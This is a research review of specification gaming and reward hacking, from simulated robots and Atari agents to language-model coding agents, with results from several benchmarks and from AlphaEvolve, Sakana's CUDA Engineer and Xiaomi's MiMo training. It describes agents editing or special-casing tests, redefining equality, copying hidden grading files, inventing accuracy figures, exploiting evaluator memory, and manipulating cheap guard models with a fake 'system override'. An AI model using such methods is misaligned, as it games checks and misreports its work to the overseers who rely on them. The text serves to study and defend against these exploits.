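Many simulations contain limits that unintentionally affect which exploits are possible. In a common task, a simulated humanoid learns to walk, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a set height. The cutoff saves computing time, because the algorithm learns little from a robot thrashing on the floor. It also rules out every way of moving that keeps the torso near the ground.

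In one of the 26 machine learning anecdotes collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Sumeet Batra's team removed this cutoff while using a method that looks for many different gaits, sorted by how long each foot touches the ground. Without the cutoff, the humanoid fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor. The team had assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible.

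The same collection describes a limit that researchers added while training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents were winning more and more, but by running outside the area in which the training software controlled them instead of learning to fight. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well. The researchers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

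Both changes altered what a candidate could reach and added no new term to the reward. But these are anecdotes about single changes, and neither includes scores from matched runs with and without the limit.

### Noise against precise timing

Another kind of limit leaves every action available but makes it hard to carry out a long sequence exactly. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the standard research emulator started each game in the same state. The same moves always produced the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a good sequence without learning to respond to the game.

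In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues proposed "sticky actions" to prevent this. In each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of executing the one the agent just chose.

This disrupts exact timing much more than ordinary play. If a trick needs 50 changes of action, each in exactly the right frame, the probability that all 50 happen on time is 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 1.8 million. Most agents, however, hold each action for about four frames. The chance that a new action takes effect within those four frames is 1 − 0.25<sup>4</sup>, or 99.6%, so an agent that can tolerate a delay of a twentieth of a second is barely affected.

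Machado and colleagues tested this with three algorithms. The Brute records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one, with an occasional random change. Sarsa estimates the value of actions from hand-designed features of the screen, and DQN estimates it with a neural network. Each entry below gives the average score without sticky actions, then with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
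|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute had the best scores in Asterix and Space Invaders before the change and the worst in every game after it. The other two had modest losses, though Sarsa's scores in Asterix and Space Invaders fell by nearly a fifth.

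The kind of noise also matters. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent that has already hopped far enough can switch to doing nothing, and the hop will probably stop in time. If the emulator instead delayed every action by a random amount, or replaced some actions with random ones, even a careful agent would fall more often.

A simpler precaution is to start each game from a different position. Machado and colleagues point out that the game remains perfectly predictable after that, so an agent could still exploit a bug that needs exact timing, such as the one they mention in Q\*bert. They did not test whether sticky actions stop agents from exploiting it. The experiment shows that noise defeats memorised sequences, so it should also make precisely timed exploits less effective. It should have little effect on exploits that don't need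 exact timing. For example, an agent that circles the same spot for small rewards, which Machado and colleagues say happens in some games, loses little if one of its moves arrives a frame late.

### Exploiting a learned copy of Doom

Experimenters can also add noise to the evaluator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

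The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next picture's 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action, and to predict whether the player would die. Together, these networks could imitate the game. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a controller that survived as long as possible in the imitation.

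In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. None of this worked in the real game. The controller was a simple formula with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, so its hypothesis space was small by the standards of neural networks. But it could read the internal state of the network that imitated the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

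A setting called temperature controlled how random the imitation was. At each step, the second network gives probabilities for several possible futures. In the usual scheme, a temperature of *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a monster has a 5% chance of firing at a temperature of 1, the chance falls to about 0.3% at 0.5 and less than one in a trillion at 0.1, and rises to about 7% at 1.15 and 9% at 1.3.

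| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the time limit in the imitation but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which average 210. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so nearly any controller gets a perfect score. The search therefore had nothing to learn from at that setting, and the result is not really evidence of a clever exploit.

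More noise made the imitation harder than the real game and its flaws less dependable, much as random variation does in Jakobi's minimal simulations. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored lower in the imitation than at any lower temperature, but it reached 1,092 in the real game, well above the best published score of 820. Choosing the temperature by the score in the imitation would have selected the worst of the five controllers in the real game, so finding the right setting required testing there.

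When the noise was raised to 1.30, the controller's score in the real game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task, because the imitation had become too difficult to learn much from. Its real scores were more consistent, though, with a standard deviation of 139, against 556 for the controller trained at 1.15.

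## Experiments that remove or add options for language-model agents

A language model that can only write an answer can affect its score only through the text of that answer. If it also has a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and a folder of files, it may be able to read the grader's code, edit the tests, replace software the tests rely on, or write a program that does any of these things. A designer who allows a shell allows everything that a program with the same permissions could do, which is more than anyone can list.

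*Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds eight file commands to the player's moves in ordinary text games. A Wordle player, who could otherwise only guess words, can also open a hidden file that contains the answer. Across 12 models, agents opened such files in 12.7% of runs, which would have been impossible without the added commands.

Another planted exploit was a bug in the game's rules, such as letting the player put a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi. Agents exploited bugs of this kind in 34.8% of runs, though a weak player could also do so by accident. Exploiting the bug takes only an ordinary move, but the file commands let the agent read the game's source code and find out that the move works. Tools can therefore widen the effective search space even when the exploit itself doesn't use them.

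Internet access has a similar effect. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had unrestricted internet access and instructions not to cheat, a panel of nine model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the violations were lookups of the original source code.

A small action space is not necessarily safe, however. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings with an exploit available, five of which involve no coding. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong answer will score highest. It can do nothing except choose an option, yet this setting had one of the three highest average exploit rates. (Some models may have taken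 the hint as an instruction.)

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploits by making honest success impossible. It takes two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects), and changes their tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input.

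The instructions required agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a wrong test. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions. In the theory's first-pass ratio, *e*/(*e* + *c*), the density of intended solutions *c* is zero, so a search that continues until something passes can only end on an exploit.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues found four methods in the transcripts:

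- Editing the tests.
- Recognising a particular test and returning whatever it expects.
- Counting calls to a function, so that the same input can produce a different result the second time.
- Redefining "equals". One test required a value to match two different strings, and GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any string.

The researchers then varied what agents could do with the tests. Hiding the tests cut the exploit rate almost to zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to handle unexpected tests. But agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

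Some of that lost performance may not have been legitimate. A monitoring model flagged some of the passing transcripts from the solvable tasks, and most of the flagged transcripts that Zhong and colleagues read contained exploits.

With read-only tests, the scoring system undid any changes to the test files, so editing them no longer helped, and performance on the solvable tasks recovered. The other three methods still worked because they require only the ability to write code, which the agent needs to do its job.

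How much this restriction helped depended on the model. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Read-only access worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1. The restriction would have achieved little if that model had moved to the nearest unblocked strategy, so banning one option can help when an agent strongly favours it.

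### With and without tools

Zhong and colleagues also compared two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its task. On LiveCodeBench, the minimal scaffold shows the model the tests and lets it submit code and get feedback for up to ten turns. The full scaffold adds a shell, a Python interpreter, a text editor and a tool for writing down thoughts, and allows 25 turns. Most models exploited the tests more often with the full scaffold, even when they solved fewer ordinary problems with it, though o3 was the main exception.

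This comparison comes close to testing the effect of the action space, but the full scaffold also gives the model more turns. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are also more inclined to exploit tests when they have tools because companies mostly train them with tools.

The SWE-bench comparison fits that suspicion. Both scaffolds have a shell and a limit of 50 turns. A shell can already edit files and run Python, so the full scaffold makes these actions more convenient but adds almost no new ones. Exploits and legitimate solutions were still both more common with the full scaffold. Better tools seem to have changed which actions the models were likely to take.

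Even with the minimal scaffold, which provided no tools, GPT-5 exploited 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when given loose instructions. It could only submit a program, but a program can count its own calls or redefine "equals", so the hypothesis space was still very large despite the narrow action space.

### Adding a way out

Giving an agent another option can reduce exploits, so breadth alone does not explain them. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss of performance on the solvable tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which started at 50%.

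The first-pass ratio explains how an extra option can help. If the agent can also ask for help, and does so with probability *s* at each step, the chance that the run ends on an exploit becomes

*e* / (*e* + *c* + *s*).

On an impossible task, *c* is zero. The ratio is 1 if the agent has no exit. If it can exit by asking for help, and is ten times as likely to do that as to find an exploit, the ratio falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If the agent hardly ever takes the exit, the ratio stays near 1, which may be the case for Opus 4.1.

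The original instructions had already told agents to stop when they found a faulty test. But the set-up kept sending them feedback on failed submissions and was designed for them to continue, so they could not really stop. The exit also shortens runs, which leaves agents less time to find an exploit. Shorter runs probably explain only a small part of the effect, because allowing repeated submissions had raised the average exploit rate from 33% to 38%.

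Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a similar exit in three settings whose tasks the agent could not complete honestly. It strongly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI, but exploits by other developers' models stayed the same or increased slightly. The exit worked less well in the two coding settings than in the third, where the agent has to summarise several articles but the file for one of them is empty. When told in that setting that they could skip a task they couldn't do, all models except Grok invented an answer less than 3% of the time, and Grok did so 7% of the time.

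Stricter instructions can have as large an effect as adding an exit, without removing any options. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt asked agents to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest told them to stop at a flawed test, explain the flaw and not bend the code to pass. The stricter wording cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The starting rates were high partly because no code can meet both demands of the loosest prompt on these tasks.

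Stricter wording had a much smaller effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the looser prompt did not ask agents to pass the tests. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, an explicit ban on hacking reduced it in all five models tested but did not eliminate it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested prompts that named the exact exploit and forbade it. These prompts reduced exploits in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already seldom used them. The exploit rate fell almost to zero in a setting where the agent records sales to reach a quota. They point out that a designer would rarely know every exploit well enough to write such a prompt.

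### Closing routes around the task

Unlike ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark covers the more usual situation in which an honest solution exists but a shortcut is easier. Thaman gave 13 models a shell, Python and a folder of files, and asked them to do work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. He planted no exploits, but he laid out the files as in common public benchmarks, with grading scripts and other leftovers that the models could access.

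In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions. Searching the log properly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the folder, found a file of grading data that the task never mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two calls. When Thaman hid that file from the agent, o3 did the search properly.

He tested four such measures, separately and together.

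| Hardening measure | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | Leaves only the task's inputs and the agent's own work within reach | 4.1% |
| Randomised outputs | Varies file names, or adds a code that later files must contain | 5.2% |
| Hardened boundaries | Runs the grader elsewhere, protects its files and rejects malformed answers | 3.8% |
| Step verification | Checks that the agent really did the intermediate work | 4.4% |
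| All four | | 0.8% |

Task success was 83.2% without hardening and 82.8% with all four measures. Removing the shortcuts had little effect because agents could usually complete the tasks without them. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced performance more because tests also help with legitimate programming.

Reduced file access is the purest restriction on what the agent can reach, and on its own it prevented a little over a third of the exploits. Step verification mainly improves the evaluator, while hardened boundaries partly restrict access and partly improve the evaluator. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original exploit rate of 6.5%, so some exploits must have been preventable by more than one measure.

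Restricting file access is not enough to prevent exploits like one of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented figures. An agent could guess at such a weakness without seeing the script, but recalculating the accuracy exposes the invented figures either way.

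### Harder tasks and longer chains

Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the available exploits. The harder versions had more data, more decoys and tighter limits, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model's rate fell. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reported more exploits as its games became harder. Both results fit the first-pass ratio, because a harder task makes intended solutions scarcer.

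ImpossibleBench seems to contradict this, since agents exploited its tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. But the altered tasks have no intended solutions, so difficulty can't make those scarcer. It probably makes the exploits scarcer instead, because on a large and complicated program the agent may need to understand a lot of code even to get a wrong solution past the tests.

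Thaman linked some tasks into chains of up to seven, where each task depended on the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became moderately more common in chains of up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off.

The extra opportunities in a longer chain would alone account for a steady rise, but not a jump. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task in every family, which is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. The agent can no longer confirm its own work, so it is more likely to take a shortcut. Because the longer chains also contain a different kind of task, they don't isolate the effect of length.

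### The same options after different training

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, where both models had the same tasks, tools and files, V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%.

The nominal action space cannot explain that difference. Thaman cautions that the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning either, because the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training. The overall gap is too large to be chance (the 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%), but the breakdown by task family is less reliable. Each family had ten runs of six steps, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%, yet the rates given for V3 are all below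 1%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model used exploits more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was 56%, far smaller than the more than twentyfold gap in Thaman's benchmark, which tested R1-Zero instead of R1. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to reach the exploit.

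They also varied how much a model could reason before acting, which is one form of search budget. All six models used exploits more often at high effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning led to fewer exploits. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. A bigger budget can evidently help a model either find an exploit or reconsider using it.

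In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed exploits develop during training. Their models had to reach a target number by combining other numbers arithmetically, and were rewarded for passing a test of the answer. They could rewrite both the puzzle file and the test file. Of eight small models trained this way, only two learned to exploit the files. The other six got better at arithmetic, although the exploit was available to them throughout.

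The researchers next trained the resistant models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to contain exploits. Reinforcement learning then led one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to exploit the files 96% of the time. The imitation training had changed the distribution from which reinforcement learning started, making a rare exploit common enough for the reward to reinforce. Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate still stayed near zero.

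The two kinds of training also led to different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned without examples, always changed the target number in the puzzle file. Read-only tests would have blocked the first model's exploit but not the second's. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, whose training has also produced exploits.

### Newer agents

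Every model tested in ImpossibleBench and the Reward Hacking Benchmark now has a successor, so the exact rates describe older models. The lowest exploit rates in Thaman's benchmark, 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, come from its standard tasks, and both models used exploits on the harder ones.

Newer results on different tasks give little reason to expect improvement. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that an agent could use to cheat, and records separately whether the agent finds a clue and whether it acts on it. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and acted on more of those they found. The newer agents thus had a wider effective search space and a greater tendency to use the clues in it.

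The older agents cheated at very different rates. When the task was to work out where a picture was taken, GPT-5 cheated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Each company's models ran in that company's own software, which may explain some of the differences.

### Hardening against stronger agents

Future agents may find exploits in evaluators that withstand today's agents. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker model can protect evaluators against stronger models. In an earlier audit, three leading models told to cheat had found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) without seeing the evaluators' code.

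The method starts by running the agent and the evaluator in separate, isolated computing environments. The evaluator's environment receives only copies of the files that the agent was supposed to produce. The agent can then no longer edit the evaluator directly, but it may still submit files that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

Next, one copy of the weaker model reads the evaluator's code and tries to cheat. When it succeeds, another copy repairs the evaluator or narrows the list of files that get copied across. The system accepts a repair only if a review finds that it preserves the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeds. The attacker then tries to cheat the repaired version.

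Zeng and colleagues ran this loop with GPT-5.6-Luna on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They then told stronger models to cheat in three situations: without help, with published exploits as hints, and with access to the evaluator's code. The rates measure how often a model can cheat when asked, so they are much higher than how often it cheats in normal use. These are the results per attempt for Claude Opus 5.

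| State of the tasks | Honest success | Cheats without help | Cheats with hints | Cheats after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Two rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Fifteen rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Full loop, no separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
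| Full loop, no checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits but was almost useless against an agent that could read the evaluator's code. At that stage, the list of copied files still usually included the agent's whole working folder. When the researchers kept that list fixed and let the loop repair everything else, Opus 5 cheated 86.6% of the time after reading the code, compared with 63.1% when the loop could also narrow the list.

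The pattern was stronger on 53 tasks about speeding up GPU code. When GPT-5.6-Sol had no help, separation cut its rate of successful cheating from 85.5% to zero. When it could read the evaluator's code, it still cheated in 96.9% of attempts after separation and 62.9% after repairs. An evaluator can therefore look secure mainly because its weaknesses are hard to guess.

One Terminal Bench task was to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. At first the attacker submitted its own versions of the tests. After the repair model blocked that, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the tests used, and then overwrote the function's replacement. In later attacks, it invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or quit early, and each attack led to another repair. After these repairs, Opus 5 failed to cheat in all three attempts, but it succeeded in all three against a version that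 the system had repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance.

Across the whole set, when Opus 5 could read the code, the first two rounds of repair reduced its success rate by 19.3 percentage points, and the last five reduced it by only 3.9.

The checks on repairs made cheating slightly easier, but without them the honest success rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known honest solutions but left a file off the list of copied files. A new honest attempt needed that file and failed, so the system rejected the repair, and the next version put the file back.

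## Exploits observed in working systems

Most of the experiments with language-model agents used tasks built or altered to study exploits. Developers also run into exploits while working on something else, such as a better mathematical bound, a faster program or a more capable model, and a few have published what happened.

### Loose checks in mathematics

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and an evaluator runs each new program and scores the mathematical object it produces. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and beat them on several. The search also exploited flaws in the evaluator, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

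It appeared in the very first problem they tried, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score is the smallest value, over all shifts *t* from 0 to 1, of

∫ *f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)<sup>2</sup>.

AlphaEvolve searched for functions that maximize a quantity mathematicians had already proved cannot exceed 0.411. It could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually arrived at a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

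Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has zero area under it, but the program reports an area of 1.

Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The area under such a function is exactly the sum of the areas of its steps, and its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts. The evaluator can therefore calculate the score without estimating what happens between sample points. They did not return to this problem, but AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds in four related ones under the same restriction. One of its step functions had 50,000 steps, so the search space was still large.

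In a problem about graphs (points with lines joining some of the pairs), the scoring rule was flawed. The problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can contain, given the share of pairs that it joins. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each plotted as one point on a chart of triangles against joined pairs. The evaluator connected the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. The search soon found an area smaller than the known true minimum.

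AlphaEvolve exploited the straight lines connecting its graphs by choosing graphs whose lines cut off as much as possible of the curve showing the true minimum share of triangles. A graph that joins half of all pairs of points need not contain any triangles, and one that joins two thirds must have triangles in at least 22.2% of its triples of points. A straight line between those two cases implies a minimum of 11.1% for a graph that joins 7/12 of its pairs, but the true minimum is 11.9%. Georgiev and colleagues had not told AlphaEvolve what the problem was and had asked only for 100 lists of numbers.

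The researchers replaced the straight lines with a proven limit on how steeply the curve can rise. With this limit, the two graphs in the example show only that the minimum at 7/12 is at most 22.2%, and AlphaEvolve must find a better graph to lower that bound. The search then converged on the correct curve, although it could still propose the same graphs as before.

In other problems, Georgiev and colleagues guarded against such errors in advance.

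| Task | Weakness of a simple check | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | Every contact must lie inside a cube of side 100 |
| A polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others | Some corners can move very close together or far apart | Fix the polygon's size and divide the error by the square of its shortest side |
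| Points that form no convex polygon of a given size | Points may almost coincide or almost line up | Reject any such arrangement |
| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | Rounding hides whether a point lies exactly on a line | Use a whole-number grid, and lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
| The largest solid that fits through a corridor with two bends | Errors build up over thousands of steps | Count only the parts that provably stay inside |

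Some of these safeguards have only minor drawbacks. AlphaEvolve still found seven touching cylinders, to a precision at which a rigorous proof becomes feasible. For the corridor, its best solid has a volume of 1.81 under the strict count and 1.84 under the estimate, both above the previous candidate's 1.77. The whole-number grid has a more serious drawback, because some valid arrangements of points and lines do not fit on any such grid, so the search can never find them. Exact arithmetic, which Georgiev and colleagues used for some other problems, is slower than ordinary rounding, so the search can test fewer candidates in the same time.

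The paper covers all 67 attempted problems, including the failures, which is rare. It describes an actual exploit in detail for only two of them and gives no count of the runs that used exploits. The safeguards must also have prevented some exploits.

### Questions to a cheap model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which the evolved programs could question a language model. In the first, a program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden function. It lost one unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and ten each time it questioned a model that had access to the function but was instructed never to reveal it. Testing a single program took hundreds of questions, so this model had to be very cheap to run.

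Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wordings that made the model reveal the function. For example, one reply began by stating that it was easy to decide whether 1/(*x* + 6) was periodic.

The exploit worked because the cheap model's replies could be any length, so a single sentence could reveal the whole formula. Georgiev and colleagues therefore accepted only "yes" or "no", and counted anything else as "yes". Ten such replies can distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, functions. The restriction seemed to help, although the model often answered hard questions wrongly. The evolved programs did better than programs that could not ask questions, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

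The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards, some of whom may lie, and three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. A program could ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. Within minutes the search found a strategy that should logically win $110 every time. It averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "if I were to ask you…".

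Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then found ways to manipulate the guards. Telling them to answer as the truthful guard earned $98, and announcing a system override that suspended their personalities earned the full $110.

Limiting the guards to "yes" and "no" could not have prevented this, because the wording of the question was still unrestricted. The exploit was also attractive because the guards did not understand the questions, which made the intended solution fail. If they had understood, the logical strategy would have earned the maximum of $110, so manipulating them could not have earned more.

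### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines a language model with evolutionary search. It translates machine-learning code into CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, and then speeds them up. Sakana claimed the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

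Outsiders soon found that some of this speed was not real. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had in effect graded its own work. Another user measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report reposted on the Kowatek blog.

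Sakana then issued a correction, which the technology site Hackster quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in several cases to avoid the correctness check. It also accepted that evolution combined with language models can find ways to trick a verification sandbox.

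When nothing checks the answer, a kernel can run fast by skipping the work. The search could find this exploit because it could write code that affected the memory the evaluation relied on. It makes more sense to keep the evaluator's data where the kernel cannot reach it, much as Zeng and colleagues separated agents from their graders, than to ban direct use of memory, because fast kernels depend on it.

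Georgiev and colleagues knew at once that a score above 0.411 was wrong. Sakana had no theorem limiting how fast a kernel could be, and its own testing did not catch the false claims.

### Published fixes in MiMo's training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on two language models, gives a fuller account of exploits in commercial reinforcement learning. Coding made up 68% of the training tasks. In a typical repair task, the agent received an old version of a real program and a description of a bug, and earned its reward if its patch passed the tests. The program's developers had usually published a fix long before.

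Xiaomi gives five examples of agents that used the internet to look for existing solutions to their tasks. One, asked to repair the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the answer in its source code. Another downloaded a current file from the astronomy library Astropy, and a third copied the whole up-to-date code of Matplotlib, a plotting library. The fourth read the change history attached to a bug report, and the fifth looked for newer versions to compare.

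This counts as an exploit here because Xiaomi wanted the agents to work out repairs themselves, a skill they will need for bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A programmer at work might do the same, and the employer might be pleased. NIST, the US standards institute, considers loopholes a particularly acute problem in evaluations of agents that can run code or use the internet.

Xiaomi cut the agents' environments off from the network. It also removed later versions from each project's Git history, the record of changes to the code, because they may include the fix. It deleted build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal the solution, but kept the third-party packages that agents needed to rebuild the program offline. Xiaomi also changed the instructions to forbid looking up existing solutions.

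A separate "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. It found many that nobody had seen during training, and kept finding more after each round of repairs. Xiaomi stopped when the hack agent could no longer find any. A stronger attacker might still find others. Xiaomi continued to audit the agents' work because a model may discover new shortcuts as it learns.

Xiaomi made two of the changes outside the environment. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on examples in which MiMo notices that it is about to cheat, corrects its reasoning and returns to the task. During reinforcement learning, a grading model compared all 16 attempts at a task and set the reward to zero for any attempt with a confirmed exploit.

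Training strengthens attempts that score above their group's average and weakens the rest. If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above it. If the grader then confirms that one of the four copied a published fix, that attempt's reward drops to zero and the average falls to 0.1875. The copied solution is now 0.1875 below average, so training makes copying less likely instead of more.

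Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout the final training run for both models. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so if the percentage refers to all of them, there could have been up to 500 confirmed exploits per step, plus any the grader missed. Xiaomi's account of these measures doesn't give a comparable rate for its early experiments. Xiaomi also changed the files, the network, the instructions, the training examples and the rewards, so nobody can tell which change contributed most to the low rate.

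In one comparison, Xiaomi isolated the effect of part of the grading by training the smaller model on coding alone, with and without a grader that compares passing patches and moves credit from the worse ones to the better ones. Agents trained without this grader increasingly added workarounds that helped to pass tests, such as suppressing errors, relaxing validation or changing settings used only in the evaluation. Agents trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

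The workarounds were common under a plain pass/fail reward and became less common when the reward also reflected quality. A finer score can therefore reduce exploits if it measures something the tests leave out. But Xiaomi reports these differences as tendencies, without counts.

For its security tasks, Xiaomi gave the agent more freedom and made the evaluator stricter. The agent has to reproduce a known bug by finding an input that crashes a program. Because complex programs can crash in dozens of unrelated ways, the evaluator accepts a crash only if its type and location match those of the bug. Unlike in CyberGym, an earlier benchmark, the agent also receives a compiled copy of the program to experiment with, which makes honest solutions easier to find.

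### How the cases came to light

Georgiev et al. and Xiaomi reported exploits in their own systems, but outside users exposed those in the CUDA Engineer. A developer may not know about its systems' exploits or may choose not to publish them, so its silence is weak evidence that there are none. Like the anecdotes from simulated worlds, these reports also seldom include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

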